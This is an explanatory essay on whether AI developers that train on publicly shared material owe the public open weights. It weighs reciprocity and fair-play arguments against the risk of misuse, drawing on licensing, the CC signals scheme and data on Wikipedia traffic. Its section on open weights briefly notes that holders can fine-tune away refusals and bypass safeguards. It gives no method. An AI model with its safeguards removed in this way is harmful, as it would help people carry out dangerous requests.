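# Do AI models trained on public data owe the public open weights? Reciprocity and the risk of catastrophic misuse

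## Open weights, public training data and why release is disputed

A large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi, gets its abilities from its weights, a very long list of numbers. Developers set these numbers by training the model on text, code and images, most of which other people made and posted publicly. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access. People disagree about whether developers who keep their weights private owe them to the public. One dispute is over what fairness requires towards the people whose work went into the model, and a separate one is over what strangers might do with the weights.

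### From collected text to a working model

Training begins with pretraining. The developer gathers a huge amount of text and code, much of it from web crawls such as Common Crawl, a free public archive, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the error is −log p, which is zero when the model was certain and correct, and very large when it gave the true token almost no chance. An optimisation procedure then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and the cycle repeats across billions or trillions of tokens. The model learns things like grammar and chemistry without anyone entering them by hand, because they help it predict the text.

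Even small models need a great deal of text. *Introducing Olmicro*, a November 2026 announcement from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes a family of five models, the largest with 2.7 billion weights. Ai2 pretrained that model on 5.07 trillion tokens, then trained it on 100 billion carefully selected tokens and another 100 billion so that it could handle longer documents. The whole run takes about a week on 128 specialised chips. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 2.8 trillion weights, about a thousand times as many.

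A pretrained model continues text, and developers must train it further to make it a useful assistant. They fine-tune it on a smaller set of chosen examples to shift its behaviour towards those examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and developers adjust the weights to favour whatever scored well. Not all the training data comes from the open web. *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, lists archives that news organisations and academic publishers sell to AI companies, records of how people use social media and shopping sites, labelled examples from specialist firms, and synthetic data generated by other AI systems. It cites 2024 reporting that major companies spend $25 million to $50 million or more on licences for private datasets.

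Training after pretraining can improve a model a lot. The Kimi team made K3.1 Pro by giving an earlier model, K3, substantially more of this training, and the score on the company's own test of long coding tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. So part of what a finished model can do comes from purchased data, paid staff and computing power. But the later training depends on pretraining, so it is hard to say what share of the result the public supplied.

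Distillation is another route, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another so that the new model gains much of the older one's ability at far lower cost. Some developers forbid this in their terms of use, while DeepSeek, a Chinese company, expressly allows it for its R1 model.

### What a download allows

A closed model's weights stay with the developer. Claude and ChatGPT are closed, so customers send text to the company's service through a chat page or a programming interface and receive an answer. An open-weight model's weights can be downloaded, run and modified by anyone, whether or not the developer publishes anything else about it. The weights are an ordinary but very large set of files. Those of Kimi K3 total 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), or a little over half a byte per weight.

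Someone who holds a model's weights can run it on private machines, so the developer never receives the prompts or answers. A hospital might want this for patient records, but a criminal might want it too. The holder can also trace which internal values change as the model works through a problem, whereas a customer of a closed service sees only what the company chooses to return.

People who have a model's weights can modify it more than any closed service allows. Some closed services let customers fine-tune a model, but only within limits that the company sets and can enforce. No company supervises people who have the weights in this way, so they can train the model to draft Welsh legal documents or to stop refusing dangerous requests. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, measured how well the safeguards of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company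 Z.ai, resisted manipulative prompts. It added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards however robust they are.

Anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep it. A company can retire a closed model, raise its price or cut off a customer, but it cannot delete open weights from other people's computers. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) lists five distinctive properties of open models: broader access, easier customisation, the ability to adapt and run the model locally, no way to withdraw access, and no way to monitor use. It presents all five as sources of both benefit and risk, which is fair. The inability to withdraw access worries security officials, but it also gives researchers a model that no company can alter halfway through a study.

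Few people own a machine that can run a model of K3's size, and the newsletter Interconnected called the necessary computing resources "considerable". Most individuals who use the largest open-weight models will do so through a company that hosts them, though smaller models run on ordinary hardware.

### Open weights, open source and open training data

Downloadable models are usually not "open source", though people often call them that. White and colleagues separate two questions that the phrase combines: which parts of a model the developer has released (completeness) and what the licence lets others do with those parts (openness). A developer can do well on one and badly on the other.

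Kimi K3 has open weights but is not open source. Moonshot AI's licence allows anyone, free of charge, to use, copy, modify, fine-tune, redistribute and sell the model. But a business that offers customers access to language models, and whose group revenue passes $20 million in any twelve months, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Products above a certain size must also display the model's name. The usual definition of open source software rules out discrimination against groups of users or fields of activity, so the licence does not meet it because of the condition on hosting companies.

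The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the definition, also asks AI developers for the training code and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a comparable system. Few developers supply this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe. One exception, from outside the commercial mainstream, is Olmo 3, a family of models that Ai2 released in late 2025. The institute's *Olmo 3* describes publishing the "entire model flow", meaning every stage of development, with the means to trace the model back to its training data.

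Open training data is a separate category, because a developer can describe a dataset in detail without releasing it. With Olmicro, Ai2 published the data, along with the training code, the evaluation results and 1,707 snapshots of the weights taken during training. Outsiders can therefore check what the model was trained on, which is rarely possible with the models at the centre of this dispute. The first four rows below follow the survey by Nobel and colleagues, and the last follows Ai2's announcement.

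| Model | Weights | Training code | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Private | Private | Private |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Public, restricted licence | Private | Private |
| DeepSeek R1 | Public, permissive licence | Private | Private |
| Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia) | Public, permissive licence | Permissive licence | Partly open |
| Olmicro (Ai2) | Public | Public | Public |

Nobel and colleagues also count computing hardware, the hidden instructions that steer a deployed model, usage records, applications and human labour among the components that a developer can open or close separately. But most people who demand or fear release focus on the weights, because a model cannot run without them.

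### Four kinds of "public" data

AI companies often say they train on "publicly available" data. The 2024 Axios article *For AI firms, anything "public" is fair game* collected several such statements. Google said it trained primarily on publicly available material, including blog posts, media transcripts and public forums. OpenAI said it combined licensed data with information from the internet, and that it used nothing behind a password or paywall. Ed Newton-Rex, a developer who left Stability AI over its use of copyrighted work, told Axios he thought the phrase amounted to saying "We have not illegally hacked into a system."

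"Publicly available" describes how easy a work is to access, not who owns it. A newspaper's free articles are publicly available but still under copyright. So are novels posted to a file-sharing site without their authors' consent.

"Public domain" is a much narrower term than "public data". A work is in the public domain when no one holds copyright in it, because the copyright has expired, the law never granted any, or the owner gave it up. Anyone may use a Victorian novel, for example, for any purpose without asking permission.

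An openly licensed work sits between these. The author keeps the copyright but gives everyone permission in advance, often with conditions. Wikipedia's contributors, for instance, ask for credit and require anyone who adapts and distributes their text to do so on the same terms. The second condition, also common in free software, is called copyleft. Many works that people share online have no licence, and a missing licence does not amount to permission. White and colleagues cite a count of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, in which 72% of the datasets had no licence.

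"Publicly funded" data is data that taxpayers paid for, such as weather records, public health statistics and much scientific research. It need not be free to use or even to read. A university team, for example, may publish a government-funded study in a journal that charges for access. Nobel and colleagues note that publicly funded data can stay locked inside individual projects, and suggest that agencies turn their scientific archives and health records into datasets suitable for training.

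These categories overlap, and a single training set may contain all of them, but they support different complaints. Taxpayers can say that they have already paid for publicly funded research. A programmer who chose a copyleft licence can point to an explicit condition. A novelist whose book turned up on a pirate site has a grievance about consent and payment, and giving the model away might make it worse. Works in the public domain have no owner to complain. An argument that moves from one of these senses of "public" to another needs to justify the move.

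### The two arguments

Millions of people wrote the reference articles, forum answers, books and code on which pretraining depends, mostly without payment or any thought of AI. Developers have turned this work into products that they sell. The reciprocity argument is that those who benefit so heavily from the work of others owe something back. Under the strong form of this argument, they owe open weights, so that everyone who contributed can use the model, study it and build on it without the company's permission.

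The misuse argument is that a model that is good at finding software flaws or solving laboratory problems could help a small group carry out a cyber or biological attack they could not otherwise manage. A company that keeps the weights private can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns, close accounts and repair failed safeguards. It permanently loses these powers once it publishes the weights, and a single capable and malicious user may be enough to cause a disaster. Proponents of this argument conclude that developers should withhold the weights of the most capable models, even if they owe the public a great deal.

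### How far behind open-weight models are

Both arguments concern models whose weights are still private, so it matters how far ahead these are of the models anyone can download. They are months ahead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a closed model on public sale first reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 337 and was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day every day until someone publishes better weights. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it on 4 November.

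Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as a closed OpenAI model from the previous December. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, gives the largest estimate. It found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private questions. A likely reason for the difference is that public questions end up in training data, or that developers tune their models to them, which would inflate the scores of the models that rely on this most. If so, the private tests are more accurate, and three months understates the gap.

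The gap also depends on the task. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, the Kimi team reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Mozilla found closed models clearly ahead in professional knowledge work, and Barry found open models 6-7 months behind in cyber ability (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). All these comparisons use closed models that customers can buy. Raschka points out that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they didn't release.

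## The claim that models built from public material should be public

In 2022 James Keller sent a one-page comment to a committee that advises the US government on AI. Keller wrote that large models had learned from data "gathered from public sources", and asked how one company or institution could then own them. Keller thought it "logical and ethical" that such a model should be "openly accessible for all to use", and that every innovation resulting from it should keep the same open licence.

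Keller makes one of the strongest versions of the reciprocity claim, asking for downloadable weights and for innovations built on the model to keep its licence. A firm that fine-tunes the model for hospitals would then have to share its version, and perhaps a drug company that uses the model to find a molecule would have to share the molecule. Keller doesn't say how far this requirement extends. Keller also calls for full consent from everyone whose data goes into training, and for a worldwide system in which all people have an equal vote on AI policy. But if people had consented, and had waived their rights to what the model generates (as Keller also suggests), it is less clear why the developer would still owe them the model.

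Keller also moves from a question about ownership to a demand for access. The reciprocity claim is about access, which is separate from ownership. A government could own a model and keep its weights secret, while Moonshot AI owns Kimi K3 and lets anyone download it.

### The argument in four premises

Keller offers a conclusion and one reason for it. Getting from one to the other takes at least four premises:

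1. A model's abilities come largely from material that the public made.
2. Whoever benefits from what others share owes a fair return.
3. Developers owe this return to the public at large.
4. The fitting return is the model's weights.

If all four claims are true, developers owe the public open weights. Without the fourth, they owe the public something, but it could be money.

There is good evidence that AI models depend on public material. Huang and Siddarth (2023), in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*, report that developers drew on Wikipedia, books, billions of Reddit comments and hundreds of terabytes of images. They also count contributions other than training data, such as open-source software libraries and the work of Common Crawl. The makers of WebText, a dataset behind OpenAI's GPT models, used the "karma" scores that Reddit users give one another to choose what to include,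 so the public helped select the training data as well as write it.

"Largely" is harder to defend, since paid staff, purchased data and computing power also contribute. But a defender of the claim doesn't need to give a percentage. It may be enough that the public's contribution was very large and that developers paid for little of it.

Creative Commons, the non-profit whose free licences cover tens of billions of works, has given the fullest statement of the duty to give back. In April 2025 it argued that its licences have always had a legal side, which sets out what others may do with a work, and a social side, which is an understanding that people share because others share too. Creative Commons thinks commercial developers are breaking this understanding when they take in shared work without credit and send crawlers that push up the hosts' server bills. It says those who benefit from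 the commons should give back if they are in a position to, a condition that exempts a schoolchild who copies facts from Wikipedia but not a company with billions in revenue. Creative Commons rejects any compulsory one-for-one exchange, and says its statement is not about policy or laws.

Huang and Siddarth are more cautious. They leave open how far public data creates obligations to the people who made it, and put more emphasis on damage. People who get their answers from a model may stop visiting the site that supplied them, and then stop contributing to it, an effect known as the "paradox of reuse". Machine-written text of unknown quality may also fill the web. This damage is a separate reason to give something back, because those who damage a shared resource should help repair it, whether or not benefiting from it creates a debt. But that argument supports funding Wikipedia's servers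 or clean datasets much better than it supports releasing weights, which could add to the machine-written text on the web.

The claim assumes that developers owe the public at large, but they might instead owe individual authors or the institutions that look after their work. Huang and Siddarth doubt that paying individuals for public web data is practical, since much of it is hard to trace to any owner. They add that paying by quantity would reward people for being "more online". Creative Commons' *Advancing CC Signals* (2026) concedes that with current language models it generally isn't possible to connect a particular response to a particular training source.

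These are good reasons not to send tiny payments to millions of people, but they don't show that the debt is owed to everyone. A borrower who loses a lender's address doesn't then owe the money to the whole town. The public includes people who have never posted anything online, and a defender of the claim has to explain why they should share in the return.

Writers who agree up to this point often part company over the weights. Creative Commons lists five possible returns:

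- letting data holders signal their preferences about training
- giving credit where possible
- supporting open infrastructure
- developing datasets cooperatively
- putting weights or other components of a model into the commons

Huang and Siddarth want consortia to monitor and audit models, and norms or rules under which companies contribute high-quality data to the commons. They also suggest that people who supply feedback or specialist data should get a stake in the model or a say in how it is run. They don't propose a duty to release weights. Senator Bernie Sanders starts from the same premise about public material and argues for a public share of the wealth.

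Releasing weights still has some merit as a way to repay the public. A single release reaches everyone at once, and nobody has to work out who contributed how much. It also repays people in kind, because they shared knowledge that others could study and build on, and they get back a model they can use in the same way. Some advocates of the commons, though, consider this too little. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a developer who publishes weights while hiding the data and keeping the computing power has "redistributed an artifact without redistributing the capacity to produce or contest it". On this view, weights become a commons only when people also collectively govern the data, computing power, documentation and energy behind them. Someone who takes this view could accept that developers owe the public a great deal and still deny that releasing weights is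 enough to repay it.

### Absolute, presumptive or some return

The four premises leave open how strict the duty is. An absolute duty requires the developer to release the weights whatever the consequences. A presumptive duty requires release unless a stronger reason outweighs it. A duty to give something back lets the developer offer something other than the weights, even when releasing them would do no harm.

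Suppose a model can find and exploit flaws in hospital software far better than any tool now available. Under the absolute duty, the developer must release it. Under the presumptive duty, the developer may withhold it, but must show that the danger is real and release the model if the danger passes, perhaps because hospitals have repaired their systems. This duty could reasonably also require the developer to give the public something else in the meantime. If developers owe the public only some return, they can withhold the model and choose another way to provide that return.

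A harmless model is a better test of the presumptive duty. Suppose a company has trained a model that identifies birdsong and wants to keep the weights private to protect its sales. If lost sales are enough to override the duty, it binds almost no commercial developer. If they never count, the duty is very demanding, and some companies may not build the model at all. Anyone who defends a presumptive duty therefore needs to say which reasons can override it. Preventing mass harm is an obvious candidate and protecting an ordinary profit margin is a poor one, but many reasons, such as recovering the cost of training, fall between the two.

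Keller's comment seems to state the absolute duty, since it mentions no exceptions, but it is only one page long and Keller might accept some. Creative Commons asks only for some return, and only from those who can afford it. Neither states the presumptive version, where the conflict with the misuse argument is most interesting, because evidence of danger can't persuade someone who believes in the absolute duty, and someone who thinks developers owe only some return has no need to dispute that evidence.

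### What became of CC signals

Creative Commons tried to turn its statement into something developers could act on. In June 2025 it announced CC signals, and its general counsel called for "a new kind of give-and-take" in *Introducing CC Signals* (2025). Under the scheme, whoever looked after a large collection of works would attach a declaration, readable by machines, of what AI developers must do in order to use it. Creative Commons proposed four versions:

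| Signal | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Credit | Give appropriate credit |
| Credit and direct contribution | Also give money or help to whoever maintains the collection |
| Credit and ecosystem contribution | Also give money or help to the wider commons |
| Credit and open | Also use the material only in an open AI system |

Contributions were to depend on how much the developer used the material and how much it could afford. The "open" version came closest to Keller's position, and Creative Commons described releasing weights, code or datasets as "a form of reciprocity". But releasing weights alone would not have been enough. Creative Commons named the Open Source Initiative's definition and the two more demanding classes of the Model Openness Framework as its standards, which also call for training code, and Kimi K3 would not have met them.

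The scheme depended mostly on goodwill. Creative Commons compared it to "defining manners for machines", and Verhulst, in *A New Social Contract for AI?*, classed it as soft governance that could fill gaps left by copyright law. Creative Commons was optimistic for two main reasons. Many crawlers had for years followed robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a website's owners don't want crawled. Also, developers who ignored people's wishes would discourage sharing, which would eventually make their own models worse. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because a developer that ignores the signals gets the data now, while the loss of future sharing falls on every developer, including those that behaved well.

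Critics responded within days. In *Why CC Signals* (2025), Creative Commons replied that it wanted those who draw on the commons to give something back, without treating knowledge as a commodity. It had planned a trial version for November 2025, but its progress report that December, *CC Signals* (2025), instead described two pilots. One, on a Mozilla platform for sharing datasets, was to test whether the signals could have some legal force. The other adapted the ecosystem contribution for RSL, a developing standard that lets rights holders state their licensing terms in machine-readable form.

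By April 2026 Creative Commons no longer thought goodwill was enough. People it consulted had consistently said that signals without enforcement "do not meaningfully shift power" (*Update on CC Signals*, 2026). In its new plan, *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026), it requires attribution, supports limited ways to opt out of AI use, and promises enforceable terms for access to whole collections, with public-interest uses exempt. Open weights are not among the plan's aims. In November 2026 Creative Commons met the Wikimedia Foundation, Cambridge University Press, the Munch Museum and others to refine the first legal tool, which is now a standard contract for organisations that offer bulk access to their collections. It expects to release a trial version in early 2027.

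Unlike a debt of gratitude, a contract binds a developer because the developer agreed to it, whether or not the data turns out to be useful. But it doesn't cover text that developers collected years ago, and it can't bind a company that never signs. The history of CC signals is therefore good evidence that appeals to reciprocity alone won't get much from developers. It does little to show that developers owe nothing, since people often fail to meet their obligations.

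### Neighbouring arguments for release

People who want open weights often combine the reciprocity argument with others. Some of these are stronger, but they depend on different facts.

One argument for open weights is that openness has good effects. The Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), for example, argues that open models help activists resist authoritarian governments. An open letter that Nvidia organised in July 2026, and that OpenAI and Google signed late according to Masnick (2026), also argues from benefits rather than debt. An argument from benefits applies equally to a model whose developer paid for all of its training data. It must also be weighed against the harms, so a large enough danger defeats it. A debt isn't straightforwardly one more benefit to weigh, so the reciprocity claim needs separate treatment.

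Another argument for the claim is that developers took the data wrongly. Courts have split on whether they did. Hollich (2026), in *Keeping the Internet Human*, a Creative Commons presentation, lists an American ruling that training was fair use (*Bartz v. Anthropic*) and another that it was not (*Thomson Reuters v. Ross*). A German court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright by storing song lyrics in its model and reproducing them. But the reciprocity claim doesn't depend on wrongdoing, since even an invited dinner guest may owe the host an invitation. Wrongdoing creates a different obligation. If developers did take work unlawfully, the usual remedy is to compensate the owners or stop using the work. Giving the model to everyone else would be an odd way to compensate the owners.

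A licence might also require release. Copyleft licences already do this for some software, and a few programmers want "training copyleft", which would extend the requirement to models trained on the licensed work. The duty would come from the terms of the author's permission, so it would bind even a developer that gained nothing from the work. But it would not apply where the law lets developers train without permission. Creative Commons says that in many cases its licence conditions do not apply to AI training.

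### When taxpayers paid

The public-funding argument is simpler. Taxpayers should have what they paid for. This works well when the state paid for the model itself. Mozilla gives the example of a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes the consortium's more recent release. The weights and code are under a permissive licence, and every training dataset is public. Users must accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading the model.

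The public is the customer, so it can make release a condition before it pays. This justification doesn't require a theory of reciprocity, and it would be just as good if the consortium had licensed all its data from publishers.

Taxpayers' claim to a model is much weaker when public money paid only for the material used to build it. Governments fund weather records and basic research partly so that businesses will use them. A company that builds a farming app on public weather records doesn't owe every farmer a free copy of the app. Taxpayers can reasonably demand access to the records, because they paid for them. To claim the app, or the weights of a commercial model, they also have to argue that whoever benefits from shared work owes something in return, which is the reciprocity claim with taxpayers as the contributors.

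The argument also supports access for fewer people than open weights reach. Swiss taxpayers funded a model that people in Peru can download. That may be a good use of Swiss money, but paying for the model only justifies access for the Swiss.

Public funding can also be proposed as a remedy, which is a separate matter. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that open models need public infrastructure and institutions because few organisations can afford to train and run them. Their argument is based on people's future needs, so it would hold even if no developer had ever used a public dataset.

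### Three test cases

Imagine three companies, each with a capable model that it keeps private. The first company trained only on data it licensed, the second on books in the public domain, and the third on posts it scraped from forums and social media. The arguments for release come apart:

| Argument | Licensed data | Public-domain books | Scraped posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Weak if the payment reached contributors | Depends on a debt to the public as a whole | Strong on benefit, doubtful on the form of return |
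| Good effects | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |
| Wrongful taking | No | No | Possibly |
| Licence | Only if the contract requires release | No | Only if a post's licence requires it and covers training |
| Public funding | Only if taxpayers paid | Only if taxpayers paid | Only if taxpayers paid |

Whether a company that licensed its training data has already paid what it owes depends on who got the money. A forum's owner can sell a licence to posts that its users wrote without pay, and Huang and Siddarth warn that large rights holders may rewrite their standard terms to acquire training rights to everything they contract for. The company would then have paid for its data without paying the people who made it. Their complaint might be mainly against the forum's owner, though, and it would be about money rather than open weights.

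Public-domain books test the reciprocity argument on its own, because nobody can complain of theft or a broken licence. Most of the authors are dead, so anyone who still feels that a model trained on these books should be open must think that the public as a whole can be owed something. But a publisher can print *Bleak House*, sell it at a profit and owe nobody a free copy, and copyright expires so that people can do this. A defender might reply that an AI company gains far more, and Creative Commons does direct its demand at developers who benefit "disproportionately". But then the debt comes more from the size of the gain than from the use of shared work, and a tax on large profits would be at least as appropriate as open weights.

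Most people whose posts are scraped are alive and unpaid, and many wrote to help strangers. Someone who spent years answering programming questions might see an open model as the right return because it carries on that work. Others would see it as a further injury. In 2019 news broke that an IBM dataset, built largely from openly licensed Flickr photographs, was helping to train facial recognition systems. Anna Tumadóttir, the chief executive of Creative Commons, recalls the episode in *A Principled Approach as the Sands Shift* (2026) as a clash between what the licences allowed and what people had meant by sharing. Many of the people in those photographs would surely not want a company to repay them by publishing the weights of its facial recognition model.

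## Whether benefiting from shared work creates a debt, and to whom

People often benefit from one another's work without owing anything for it. A café next to a popular theatre sells more coffee on show nights, but nobody thinks it owes the actors a share. Anyone who believes AI developers owe something has to explain how they differ from the café. Philosophers have worked on this problem for decades, mostly to explain why citizens should obey the law, but the principle they debate also covers tenants' groups and shared wells.

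### Fair play and its critics

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that when people run a joint enterprise under rules that limit what each may do, those who have followed the rules have a right to expect the same from anyone who has benefited. John Rawls gave a fuller version of this principle in 1964, which Simmons (1979) examines condition by condition in *The Principle of Fair Play*. The scheme must be just and must benefit its members. Cooperating must require some sacrifice from each of them, and a person must be able to enjoy the benefits without cooperating. Rawls added that the scheme must depend on nearly everyone's cooperation, though Simmons sees no reason for this condition. Anyone who has accepted the benefits of such a scheme must then do their part, whether or not they agreed to.

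Robert Nozick attacked the principle in 1974 with a story about a public-address system. Your 364 adult neighbours draw up a rota that assigns each person, including you, a day of playing records, reading the news and telling jokes over the loudspeakers. You sometimes open your window to listen. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thinks you needn't take it, because you may have enjoyed the broadcasts and still prefer having none to giving up a day. In his view, people can't simply give others benefits and then demand something in return.

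Simmons agrees about the neighbour but thinks the story fails as an objection, because the neighbour received a benefit without accepting it. For Simmons, accepting a benefit means either trying to get it and succeeding, or taking it willingly and knowingly. In Simmons's example, a neighbourhood's tap water turns yellow and the residents vote to dig a well. Jones objects loudly and refuses to contribute. Once the others have dug and paid for the well, Jones takes water home from it every night, knowing that nobody will miss it. Jones never consented to the scheme but still seems to owe something towards it. Simmons adds that the amount a person owes should be proportionate to the benefit they take.

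An AI developer resembles Jones far more than the neighbour at the window, because it sought out the benefit. It wrote crawlers to fetch web pages and filters to pick out the useful ones, and it knew that other people had written those pages. Simmons calls benefits like these "readily available", meaning that anyone who doesn't want them can easily avoid them. A developer therefore gets little help from Nozick's example in denying the debt.

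The rest of the principle fits developers less well. Jones's neighbours had agreed to share a cost, and Jones dodged a share of it. Wikipedia is a joint enterprise too, but it doesn't require its readers to edit or donate, so someone who only reads it isn't cheating anyone. A developer who plays fair with Wikipedia would follow its licence and avoid overloading its servers.

Much of the web isn't a joint enterprise. A cooking blog, a product manual and an argument on Reddit have no common rules, and the people who wrote them gave up nothing for one another's sake. Simmons doesn't think a scheme needs explicit rules, so a defender of the fair-play argument might appeal to an unwritten custom that people who take from the web also give to it. But most people mainly read, and few would accept that they are breaking a rule by doing so. Fair play supports duties to particular projects, largely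 defined by each project's practices, but it gives much less support to a general duty to publish weights.

Lawrence Becker's account of reciprocity does not require a joint enterprise. *Reciprocity* (Becker, 1986) treats returning good for good as a basic virtue, and his later encyclopedia entry (Becker, 1998) defines reciprocating as returning good in proportion to the good received. Philosophers dispute whether this covers everything we receive or only what we invite, and Becker reports that most of them find the principle unproblematic only when the dealings are fully voluntary. A company that sends a crawler to fetch a page has clearly invited the benefit. It is less clear that the dealings were voluntary for the people who wrote the pages, since they chose to post their work but mostly had no idea that anyone would train a model on it.

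Becker's account fits a developer's situation better than fair play does, because it covers the cookery blog as well as Wikipedia. It is also vaguer, since money, credit and open weights could all be proportionate returns and Becker's definition doesn't specify which is owed.

The idea that benefiting from shared work creates a debt may also cover too much. A programmer who learned the trade from free answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, earns a salary from other people's unpaid work, and nobody expects them to pay for it. *Inspirational responsibility, intellectual property, and AI training* (2026) separates the cases by arguing that human creators can answer for how they use the work of others and AI models cannot, which gives society a reason to restrict AI training without restricting human learning. This argument supports limits on training better than it supports a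 debt, because the company behind a model can answer for its choices even if the model can't. The size of the benefit seems more important. The programmer may owe a few answers in return, while a company that has collected millions of answers and sells access to the result owes much more.

### Sharing that asks for nothing back

Some of the people supposedly owed a debt want nothing in return. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education who shares work freely online, rejected the Creative Commons statement on reciprocity. Downes (2025) argues that sharing to put the recipient under an obligation isn't sharing. "That's exchange," Downes wrote, and it turns a commons into a marketplace. Training on the commons doesn't use it up, but Downes fears that its own members will start charging for it and that people who can't pay will lose access.

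Downes can waive a claim to a return only on Downes's own work. Other people shared their work on conditions, and Downes can't waive those for them. A gift can also leave the recipient with a reason to give something back even when the giver has no right to demand it. If a stranger pulls your car out of a ditch and refuses any money, you still ought to stop for the next driver in trouble. But nobody could force you to, which partly supports Downes. If most public material came as gifts of this kind, developers ought to be generous, but the public would have no right to demand repayment.

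Hong Minhee asks whether models trained on the code of millions of free-software developers should be proprietary. Downes (2026) replies that the open content "isn't going anywhere", so anyone can train another model on it, and that many open models already exist. "Anyone" is an exaggeration, given the cost of the hardware. The argument also depends on the content staying open, as Downes recognises. If a site puts up a paywall, a company that crawled it in 2020 keeps what it collected, but newcomers no longer have the same access.

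The writer Molly White, in *Wait, not like that*, also worries that people will close off their work, but still thinks developers should pay. White describes people who give their work away and then see it used in ways they dislike, such as a Wikipedia article in an e-book on Amazon or a wildlife photograph in a collection of crypto tokens. Their natural reaction is to tighten the licence or hide the work, but White thinks this hurts the wrong people. AI companies already train on works whose owners have reserved all rights, while a paywall shuts out the readers the author was writing for. If a Wikipedia editor's work teaches a child how carbon dioxide traps heat, White doesn't much mind whether the child read it on Wikipedia or heard it from ChatGPT.

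White objects to companies draining the projects that make free knowledge possible. White therefore argues that companies should pay for the load they put on servers, as they do under Wikimedia Enterprise, a paid service for heavy users of Wikipedia's data. They should also credit their sources, so that readers can find the projects and join them. White doesn't trust companies to do this voluntarily and wants contributors to bargain collectively, as unions do. A company could meet all of these terms without releasing its model's weights.

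One reply to White is that keeping the projects alive still leaves most of the profit with the developer. If Jones paid for the wear on the bucket, the neighbours would still want a contribution to the well. But White's position has an advantage over one based on benefit alone, because it depends on damage people can observe and measure.

### What copying takes away

Economists would call a web page non-rival, since one person can copy it without preventing others from using it. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, compares AI with the enclosure of English common land between about 1600 and 1800, when landowners turned shared fields into private property and villagers lost the right to graze animals and gather firewood. Williams admits that the process differs, because AI companies haven't fenced off any existing text, but bases the comparison on how the companies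 turn common wealth into private gain and harm the communities that produce it.

The first of these takes nothing from anyone. That doesn't cancel a debt based on benefit, since nobody missed the water that Jones took either, but a complaint about loss needs evidence of harm. Becker counts both returning benefits and making restitution for harm we cause as part of reciprocity.

The best evidence of harm concerns the load on servers. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, reported that the bandwidth used to download images and video from Wikimedia had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of programs collecting material for AI models. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres near its readers, so those pages cost little to serve. Crawlers also fetch rarely read pages, which have to come from the core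 data centres at greater cost. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, so many people played a long video of a 1980 debate that some of Wikimedia's connections filled up for about an hour. Wikimedia could normally have absorbed the surge, but the bots had left it less spare capacity.

A Wikipedia editor responded that the foundation was partly to blame because it had offered no bulk download of its media files for over a decade. Mueller answered that crawlers also take content that is available in bulk. Even if the editor is right about the images, the foundation still pays for the traffic. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) asks how far the hosts of shared material are subsidising AI development, and in the case of crawling they clearly are. Pew Research Center counts more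 than 88 billion views of Wikipedia by bots of all kinds in 2025.

It is harder to blame AI for lost readers. Between March and August 2025, human page views of Wikipedia were 8% lower than a year earlier, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. This matters because Wikipedia's donors and new editors come from its readers. But the decline began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Wikipedia at 25* (Henner, 2026), an essay by a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, traces it to 2016. From then to 2025, yearly page views of Wikimedia's sites fell from 194 billion to 177 billion and new registrations fell from 317,000 a month to 202,000, while the number of internet users grew by 83%. Henner blames a change in how younger people look for information and says AI sped up the decline but did not start it.

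*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) offers better evidence about the cause by comparing articles that resemble ChatGPT's answers with articles that don't. After ChatGPT launched, views of the similar articles fell relative to the others. Edits seemed to fall too, but that result was inconclusive.

Stack Overflow has had the sharpest decline. Research reviewed in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) found that activity there fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, mostly among newer users. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) sampled 54,600 questions over five years and used an AI model to sort them by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before the release to 6.7% three years later.

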